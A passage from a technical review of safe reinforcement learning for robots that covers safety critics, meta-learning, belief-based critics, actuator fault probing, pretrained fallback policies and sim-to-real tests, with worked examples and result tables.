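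A smaller log may be enough. On HalfCheetah, MESA performed almost as well with a log of only 10,000 steps, or ten episodes. That log would still contain about 600 violations if they were as common as in the full log. With 5,000 steps or fewer, performance got clearly worse because the critic had too little data about failure in the new environment. The navigation logs contain only 15 and 36 violations, which would be much easier to accept, but meta-learning made little difference on those tasks.

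Collecting the log with a slow or supervised robot, as Srinivasan and colleagues proposed for pretraining, would reduce the damage. But this log is meant to show how the robot behaves now, and a robot with a weak joint may behave quite differently at low speed.

### Planning with an uncertain model

An agent can also start in the new environment without any data from it, and act cautiously until it knows more. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, which transfers a model of the dynamics instead of a critic. CARL trains several networks to predict the next state and whether it is catastrophic. During pretraining the environment changes at random from episode to episode, and no input to the networks identifies the current environment, so their predictions have to cover the range of possible outcomes.

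In the new environment, CARL simulates many sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward minus a penalty that depends on the risk of catastrophe at each simulated step. A step's risk is the share of networks that predict a probability of catastrophe above a cut-off β, which is normally 0.5. If five networks predict 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, two of them exceed the cut-off and the risk is 0.4. The risk would be 0.6 with β at 0.25 and 0.2 with β at 0.75.

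This penalty subtracts 10,000 points for one network's alarm at one step, while reaching the goal in the driving task earns 100. The penalty therefore works much like a mask, because the planner avoids every alarm if it can. Unlike a Q-function, the planner looks ahead only 8 to 25 steps and recalculates the risk of each plan it considers, so the risk estimate doesn't depend on an old policy.

Zhang and colleagues then keep training the model on the source data and the new experience together. They tested the method on four simulated tasks:

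- In the driving task, a car had to turn right without touching the edge of the road. It trained with widths from 0.05 to 0.1 and met widths of up to 0.2. On the widest car, the other methods hit the edge in nearly every episode. CARL did so much less often, and it was the only method that completed the turn.
- The pole on a cart was 0.4 to 0.8 long in training and up to 2.5 afterwards. From a length of 1.5, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL only delayed the failure.
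- HalfCheetah had to run with its front foot disabled. After ten episodes CARL earned about 1,400 and had the fewest catastrophes, while the next best methods earned nearly 1,200.
- A robotic hand rotated two balls in its palm. CARL dropped them less often than the same planner without the penalty, for all six ball sizes.

That planner had the same pretraining and also kept updating its model, so the difference measures the effect of caution fairly directly. Caution reduced reward somewhat in environments like those in training, and too much of it could cause accidents. With β at 0.25, the car often failed to turn and sometimes hit a part of the road's edge that it had never encountered in training.

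A second version of CARL had no labels for catastrophes and judged each plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards. On HalfCheetah, its reward was only about 750, and it didn't reliably keep the robot's head off the ground. This is further evidence for using a separate failure signal.

In the MESA experiments, CARL performed best in the first navigation task but made little progress in the second. It also made little progress on HalfCheetah and Ant, and so mostly avoided violations there. Luo and colleagues blame its planning algorithm. Their HalfCheetah result doesn't necessarily conflict with CARL's own, which measured what an agent could achieve in ten episodes. A score that looks good after ten episodes may look poor beside those of agents that learn for much longer.

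### Giving the critic an estimate of the dynamics

MESA changes the critic's parameters, so it needs examples of failure in the new environment. If the critic instead takes an estimate of the dynamics as an input, harmless observations may be enough to change its scores. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) develops the theory of such a critic. Its input is the physical state and a belief, which assigns a probability to each environment the agent might be in. The agent updates the belief with Bayes' rule after every step.

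Their critic gives the probability of staying safe. In the discounted version, its value for a state s, which now includes the belief, and an action a is

Q(s,a) = g(s) · [(1 − γ) + γ · E[V(s′)]],

where g(s) is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one, and V(s′) is the value of the best action at the next step. Subtracting this value from 1 gives exactly the discounted failure score Q\*, with the belief added to the state. Li and colleagues also prove a result that makes the safety discount easier to interpret. If an episode has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, the value is the probability that it ends before any failure. A failure score at γ = 0.7 is therefore the probability of failing in an episode that has a 30 percent chance of stopping after every step.

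With domain randomisation, a collision that happened on only one training floor in 20 had an average score of 0.05, which passed the threshold. A critic with a belief would give the same score at first, since its belief in the slippery floor starts at 5 percent. But suppose the vehicle taps its brakes far from the wall. It slows down unusually little 90 percent of the time on the slippery floor and 5 percent of the time on the others. If that happens, the probability of the slippery floor rises to

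0.05 · 0.9 / (0.05 · 0.9 + 0.95 · 0.05) ≈ 0.49.

Driving on now scores 0.49 without discounting, and the mask rejects it. If the vehicle slows down normally, the probability falls to about 0.006.

The critic's scores also reflect what the agent will learn. A vehicle that drives on without testing its brakes collides 5 percent of the time. One that taps them first, and stops early if they seem weak, collides only when the floor is slippery and the test fails to detect this, which happens 0.5 percent of the time. Tapping the brakes first therefore gets a better safety score than driving on, even though the tap doesn't directly help the vehicle avoid the wall.

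Computing exact beliefs is impractical for complex systems, so a neural network summarises the recent history instead. This version reportedly performs well on standard benchmarks. The belief is also limited by what training covered, because Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of an environment that started at zero. If training included no floor as slippery as the new one, the belief will settle on the closest floor from training.

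*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adapts a network through its inputs while its parameters stay fixed, but the network is a policy rather than a critic. The paper reports that this policy kept to its safety constraints on tasks that differed substantially from those in pretraining.

#### Starting from a policy that is safe everywhere

The agent still needs a safe way to behave while it gathers evidence. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses training to find one policy that meets the safety constraint in every training environment and a set of policies that are each nearly optimal in one of them. In the new environment, the agent starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the others as it learns which ones suit that environment.

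A mixture draws one policy at random and follows it throughout, so its expected safety is the weighted average of the policies' expected safety. Suppose the safe policy meets the constraint with 2 units to spare, and another policy might miss it by 8. The agent can use the second policy up to 20 percent of the time and still meet the constraint on average. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that their method stays within the constraint with high probability while it learns, and that the amount of data it needs depends on how varied the environments are rather than on the number of states and actions. In a gridworld test, it learned faster than the methods they compared it with.

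The result assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin in every possible environment. Like a robust guide, such a policy may not exist, or may be too cautious to learn much about the new dynamics. An average constraint also protects poorly against a failure that destroys the robot, because the riskier policy runs in some episodes.

### Changes that leave no trace

All of these methods assume that the agent detects a new environment on entering it or soon after. An agent could monitor for failures that its critic didn't predict, but this is slow and the failures do harm. If a critic predicts failure in 1 percent of episodes and the true rate is 5 percent, there is a 36 percent chance that the first 20 episodes pass without a failure. Comparing predicted and observed movements is faster. If the vehicle brakes fully for one step of 0.05 seconds, it loses about 0.39 metres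 per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and about 0.20 if the coefficient is 0.4.

The vehicle has to brake to find this out, because cruising at a steady speed may look the same on both floors, however long it lasts. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. They prove that if a policy never takes an action whose outcome has changed, everything it observes has the same probability as before, so no test on that data can detect the change. This is a problem for safety critics because a careful agent seldom needs its emergency manoeuvres. It can lose the ability to perform them without noticing, while its critic still gives low risk scores to actions that are safe only if those manoeuvres work.

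Their method therefore probes the machine before the next task is known. Each probe sends a short pulse to one actuator, such as the motor in a joint. The program compares the response with two predictions, one for a healthy actuator and one for a weakened one, and updates the probability that each actuator is faulty. It then chooses the next probe based on the expected value of the information it would provide. The program also uses the response to estimate how much strength the actuator has left, but it relies on this estimate only if the response looks more like a fault than like normal operation. After an alarm, it can run up to two more trials to refine the estimate.

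In the main experiments, one actuator on a simulated robot dropped to 35 percent of its normal effect. The program had roughly three to seven chances to probe between the fault and the start of the next task, depending on the timing. The table compares the program's detection rate with the best of seven other ways of choosing and interpreting probes.

| Robot | Actuators that might be faulty | New method | Best alternative |
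|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% |

The humanoid has more actuators than the program had chances to probe, so most of its faults went undetected. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, increasing the chances to probe from two to six raised the average detection rate from 19.8 percent to 68.9 percent.

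### Deciding whether to go ahead

After probing, the program prepares a corrected policy for each possible task. If it assigns near-certain probability to a motor having 35 percent of its strength, it multiplies the commands to that motor by 1/0.35, or about 2.9. If it assigns 50 percent probability to that fault and 50 percent to the motor being healthy, the multiplier is about 1.2. It then predicts the policy's performance on a scale from 0 to 1, accounting for uncertainty about the fault and disagreement between its models. The program uses the policy only if the predicted mean minus three standard deviations is at least 0.85. A task with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02 passes because this lower bound is 0.89. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the bound is 0.80 and the program abstains.

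If the predictions are well calibrated, performance should fall below the bound at most 10 percent of the time. In tests on four of the robots, it fell below the bound 15.4 percent of the time. On two simulated walking tasks with faults more or less severe than any in the calibration data, this rate was 26.7 percent, even though the program abstained 63.7 percent of the time. Using the strength estimate even when a response looked normal reduced abstention to 15.3 percent and raised the rate of broken bounds to 29.3 percent. Abstaining more often therefore made the bounds only slightly more reliable, and the stated confidence was too high for unfamiliar faults.

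The bound concerns task performance, not the probability of failure, and Nguyen and Huynh say that it isn't a formal safety guarantee. Abstaining doesn't necessarily make the robot safe either, because the fallback in the main experiments is the nominal policy, which doesn't account for the fault. An agent with a safety critic would need a more cautious fallback, such as stopping, asking for help or using a policy that stays safe with the weakened actuator.

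The method also assumes that at most one actuator has changed and that its response shrinks roughly in proportion to its strength. All the tests were simulations. In a battery system, where the response was more complicated, the method came to assign high confidence to wrong strength estimates. On a power grid, the program sometimes requested more output from a weakened generator than it could deliver.

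The probes have a fixed penalty per step in these experiments, but the program doesn't estimate how dangerous each one is. For example, pulsing a leg joint could tip over a robot that is standing on that leg. Nguyen and Huynh leave the design of probes under safety constraints to future work. Until someone solves it, a person would have to approve each probe, or the agent would have to rely on the critic whose accuracy is in doubt.

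## From simulation to physical robots

In most experiments so far, researchers changed only one or two physical parameters in a simulator. Moving to a physical robot changes many at once, and failures can damage the hardware. Srinivasan and colleagues left such tests to future work, and other groups have since tried learned safety estimates on a race car and on four-legged robots. Only the race car was still learning its task during the physical tests.

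### What changes outside the simulator

Some of the changes alter the dynamics, while others alter only what the critic observes.

| Change | Alters the dynamics | Alters the observations |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Yes | No |
| Contact forces missing from the simulator | Yes | No |
| Motors that respond late | Yes | No |
| Measurements that arrive late | No | Yes |
| Sensor noise | No | Yes |
| Lighting and camera images | No | Yes |

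The vehicle in the earlier example needs 0.25 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If its position measurements arrive 0.05 seconds late, it is 0.1 metres closer to the wall than measured. The critic rates driving on as safe at a measured distance of 0.3 metres, but the vehicle is really 0.2 metres away and can no longer stop in time. If the brakes respond 0.05 seconds late instead, the measurements are right, but the stopping distance grows to about 0.35 metres and the vehicle also hits the wall. A better position estimate would fix the first problem without any change to the critic. In the second case, the critic's scores are wrong because they reflect brakes that respond immediately.

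The division isn't perfect, because the policy usually acts on the same observations as the critic. A policy that receives wrong distances steers worse, so the true risk of collision rises even if the floor and motors match the simulator.

In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) randomised the observations and the dynamics separately when simulating a four-legged robot. For the observations, they added errors to the joint readings and changed the measured distances to obstacles by up to about 20 percent. For the dynamics, they varied the friction and the robot's mass and applied random extra torques to the joints. Without the extra torques, the robot hit the ground with its head while running, because its real motors behaved differently from the simulated ones. They also replaced some distance readings with false ones. Without the false readings, the robot sometimes trembled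 near walls, which it had never encountered in simulation.

### Learning on the robot or only running on it

A critic is less likely to fail on a robot that runs a finished policy than on one that is still learning. Developers can first check the critic against the finished policy in the simulator. A policy that is still learning keeps changing, and the reward can push it towards dangerous actions that the critic wrongly approves.

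Learning also takes many more runs than testing. A robot that collides in 2 percent of its runs has about a 55 percent chance of completing 30 test runs without a collision, but it would collide about 20 times over 1,000 episodes of learning.

Recovery RL's surgical robot learned on hardware, but its critic had trained on violations recorded on the same robot, so the experiment didn't test transfer from a simulator.

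### Falling back on a pretrained policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, a method that keeps a pretrained cautious policy, the *prior*, as a fallback while the agent learns a better one. The prior can come from a simulator or from recorded data. For the simulated experiments, they trained it with SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between randomised simulators. Safety again means keeping the expected total cost within a budget.

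The agent also learns a model of the dynamics, made up of several neural networks that each predict the next state. The more their predictions differ, the more uncertain the model is. SOOPER uses this model to train a pessimistic cost Q-function:

Q(s,a) = expected discounted sum of (cost + λ · model uncertainty).

This sum assumes that the agent takes action a now and follows the prior from then on. The weight λ sets how strongly uncertainty counts as cost. Before each action, the agent calculates

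cost so far + γ^t · Q(s,a),

where t is the current time step and the cost so far is also discounted. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior chooses one.

Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 3. The model predicts a further cost of 1.2, and its uncertainty adds 0.5, after discounting. The total is 4.7, so the agent can go ahead. If the action led somewhere less familiar and the uncertainty added 1.5, the total would be 5.7 and the prior would take over.

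This Q-function serves as a safety critic, but it avoids a weakness of SQRL's critic. It predicts what will happen if the prior chooses all later actions. Because the prior stays fixed, changing the task policy doesn't make these predictions out of date. SOOPER also updates the Q-function after every episode, using a model that has learned from the new data, so it doesn't depend on a critic frozen in the simulator. The method still requires the pretrained prior to be safe.

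The task policy learns in episodes simulated by the learned model. If an action would trigger the fallback, the episode ends, and the policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. If that estimate is 40 and a safe route without the fallback would earn 60, the policy learns to take that route. When Wendl and colleagues let these episodes continue instead, the agent kept incurring high costs in two of the tasks they tested.

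The policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. On the real machine, the same uncertainty raises the predicted cost, so the agent can explore unfamiliar states only as far as the budget allows.

### What SOOPER's guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. The proof makes these assumptions:

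- The prior stays within the budget under all dynamics that are consistent with the agent's initial knowledge.
- The learned model's uncertainty ranges contain the true dynamics.
- Random disturbances are independent and follow the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution at every step.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change gradually between nearby states, and the maximum rates of change are known.

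The first assumption is the hardest to check before the robot leaves the simulator. A prior that safe may not exist, just as a robust guide may not. The last assumption doesn't strictly hold in some of the paper's tasks, where the cost jumps as soon as the agent touches an obstacle. The practical version also measures uncertainty by how much the neural networks disagree, so it could miss errors they all share.

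The switching rule also seems to have a gap, because it counts costs already incurred but not risks that the agent has survived. Suppose the delivery robot's ramp tips it over 5 percent of the time, tipping over costs 1 and ends the episode, the budget is 0.1, and there is almost no discounting. The prior uses the safe corridor, so crossing the ramp once and then following the prior has an expected cost of 0.05. After a safe crossing, the cost so far is still 0, so the rule allows another. Over 20 deliveries, the expected cost reaches 0.64. The assumptions don't obviously exclude a version of this example in which the cost rises smoothly, so the theorem may need a further condition. The rule should work better when costs are small and predictable, because the agent then uses its budget gradually.

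### Five simulated tasks and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues first pretrained priors under one set of simulated dynamics and continued the learning under another.

| Task | What the cost penalises | What differed during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Cart leaving its permitted range | Pole length, motor strength |
| Two-legged walker | Joints moving too fast | Torso length, motor strength |
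| Humanoid walking | Joints bending too far | Friction, motor strength |
| Point robot reaching goals | Touching hazards or vases | Motor strength |
| Race car | Hitting obstacles, leaving the arena | No interaction between tyres and ground |

The paper compares SOOPER with SAILR, another method that switches to a backup policy, and with two general algorithms for constrained learning. All the methods started with the same prior. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget in every task. In each task, it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the budget. The paper shows the size of the violations only in charts. Each cost is an average over 128 episodes, so some episodes could have exceeded the budget even when the average did not.

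The researchers also halved the size of the point robot's goal after training the prior with the larger one. SOOPER learned faster with this prior than a method that started from the same policy but used hand-written braking as its backup. Both stayed safe. Two versions that learned from scratch hadn't succeeded after 200 episodes. A pretrained policy can therefore speed up learning as well as prevent failures, at least when the new task is a harder version of the old one.

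In another test, the agent had to swing the pole up using three successive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. Wendl and colleagues pretrained a policy on images under different dynamics, then used its image-processing network as the basis for the dynamics model. SOOPER stayed within the budget and performed almost optimally. But the images came from a simulator in both phases, so this test doesn't show how well the method would work with new lighting or a real camera.

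The hardware experiment used a small remote-controlled car that received 60 commands per second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, and its commands and position measurements were delayed. The car started with a prior from a simulator and then learned on the real track. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as the prior, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a second experiment, they trained the prior on about ten minutes of recorded driving by the real car, with similar results.

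This is a stronger test than running a finished policy, because the car explored and changed its behaviour on the real track. The car may still have touched tyres while staying within the budget, since the penalty for a collision depends on the car's kinetic energy and is small for a gentle touch. The researchers report no other methods on the real car, so it's unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning of the same prior would have caused more damage. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, which avoided most of the problems of onboard cameras.

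### A laboratory stage

In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) add a stage between the simulator and the real world. They compare this stage to testing a self-driving car on a test track. In the Sim stage, a robot learns in many randomised rooms, where collisions don't matter. In the Lab stage, it adapts to more specific and realistic rooms while a safety critic limits collisions. It then moves to real rooms.

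The critic works directly from colour images. Like other critics based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, it predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle, so it can learn from near misses. If the predicted clearance is too small, a backup policy takes over. The researchers pretrain the critic, the backup policy and the task policy together.

The task policy also receives a random input that influences which route it takes around obstacles. In the Lab stage, the program adjusts only how often it draws each value. The critic and both policies stay frozen, so the robot mainly learns which of its existing routes suit the new rooms.

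Hsu and colleagues report 4 to 77 percent fewer violations in the Lab stage with their critic than with critics trained on yes-or-no labels, as in SQRL and Recovery RL. Skipping the Sim stage, where the critic is pretrained, increased violations by 60, 11 and 65 percent in the three simplest Lab settings. If the results follow the order in which the paper introduces the settings, the smallest figure in each comparison (4 and 11 percent) comes from the setting with higher minimum speeds. That setting changes how the robot moves rather than its rooms or its goal. This would suggest that the pretrained critic was less useful when the movement changed.

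The Lab stage was also simulated in these experiments, because the method needs several hundred different rooms. The physical robot, a four-legged Ghost Spirit, only executed finished policies. Hsu and colleagues tested it in ten real indoor spaces, with three runs in each.

| Method | Reached the target | Collided | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability critic with varied routes | 23 | 4 | 3 |
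| SQRL | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Varied routes without a safety critic | 13 | 17 | 0 |

With so few runs, the difference between 4 and 10 collisions could be due to chance. It also can't be attributed to the critic alone, because SQRL lacked the varied routes. All three unfinished runs happened in one room, where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the centre. With a more lenient threshold, the robot reached the target there. But in simulated tests of the same kind of room, that threshold lowered the success rate from 79 to 68 percent. A single threshold evidently didn't suit every room, and the researchers suggest adjusting it on site.

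The method also guarantees, with 99 percent confidence, that the policies avoid collisions in at least about 71 percent of runs in new rooms, provided those rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. The real robot avoided collisions in 87 percent of its runs. Even if the guarantee holds, it allows a collision in more than a quarter of runs, which is too many for a fragile machine.

### A value network for a running robot

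He and colleagues wanted a four-legged robot to run fast without hitting anything. They trained an *agile policy* to reach goals quickly, then recorded 200,000 simulated episodes of it and trained a safety value on those. The value predicts whether the agile policy will reach its goal without a collision:

V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }.

Here ζ is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise, while l is negative inside the goal, zero at its edge and positive elsewhere. Suppose the robot hasn't collided and is far from the goal, with l at 0.9. If the next state has a value of −0.5, the current value is also −0.5, and the agile policy can continue. If the next state is a collision, with a value of 1, the current value is 0.9, which signals danger. A positive value can also mean that the robot will miss its goal without hitting anything, so the value isn't a probability of failure.

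The network scores states rather than actions, but one of its inputs is the robot's velocity. When the score reaches −0.05 or more, the robot uses the network to search for a velocity that has a safer score and still takes it towards the goal. A recovery policy then moves the robot at that velocity. In this search, the network works much like a Q-function whose actions are velocities.

He and colleagues tested the system in simulation with eight obstacles packed more closely than in most of training. They trained three versions of each method and ran 10,000 episodes. The speeds in the table are for successful runs.

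| Method | Success | Collision | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with value network and recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Policy trained with a Lagrange penalty | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The value network and recovery policy prevented about three quarters of the collisions, but the success rate hardly changed because most of those runs ended with the robot running out of time instead. That is still a better outcome if a collision would break the robot.

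The network gave poor estimates when the failure signal jumped from −1 to 1 at each collision, so He and colleagues relabelled the last ten steps before every collision with values rising from −0.8 to 1. This lowered the collision rate from 14.7 percent to 5.7 percent. Like the reachability critic of Hsu and colleagues, this result favours graded signals over yes-or-no labels. But the relabelling needs only the time of each collision, so it would also be possible with the records that SQRL uses, though nobody tested that combination here.

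The physical robot was a Unitree Go1, which ran at up to 3.1 metres per second. It used the four networks from the simulator without further training: the agile policy, the value network, the recovery policy and a network that converts depth images into distances along 11 directions. It succeeded in at least nine of ten runs in each of three settings: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and an outdoor area. The agile policy alone ran faster but collided more often. The robot also ran on icy snow and carried 12 kilograms, although its mass had varied by only 1.5 kilograms in the simulator. No failure rates were reported for these demonstrations.

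The only collision in the corridor happened because the image network failed to detect an object in the dim light. Even a perfect value network couldn't have prevented it, because its input contained no obstacle. The researchers also warn that the value network learned only from stationary obstacles. An object that moves faster than the recovery policy can react may still hit the robot.

### Safety filters that work from camera images

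Distances to obstacles can't describe every failure. A robot may spill a drink or knock over a stack of objects without touching anything forbidden. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) deals with such failures by learning a world model and calculating safety in its *latent space*, the set of compressed descriptions that the model uses in place of images. The safety filter performed comparably to versions that received the simulator's exact state. On a physical robot, it protected against spills whether a policy trained on demonstrations or a remote human operator controlled the robot. The robot didn't learn by trial and error in either case, so these were tests of safe execution.

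Unfamiliar images are a particular problem for this kind of filter. If the model gives a spilling cup the same compressed description as an upright one, the filter cannot tell them apart. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* leaves uncertainty in the filter's components, and any statistical guarantee, to future work. Seo and Bajcsy's method covers only the uncertainty that appears in its recorded data. The critic on Shithil and Liu's physical arm became less accurate in unfamiliar scenes.
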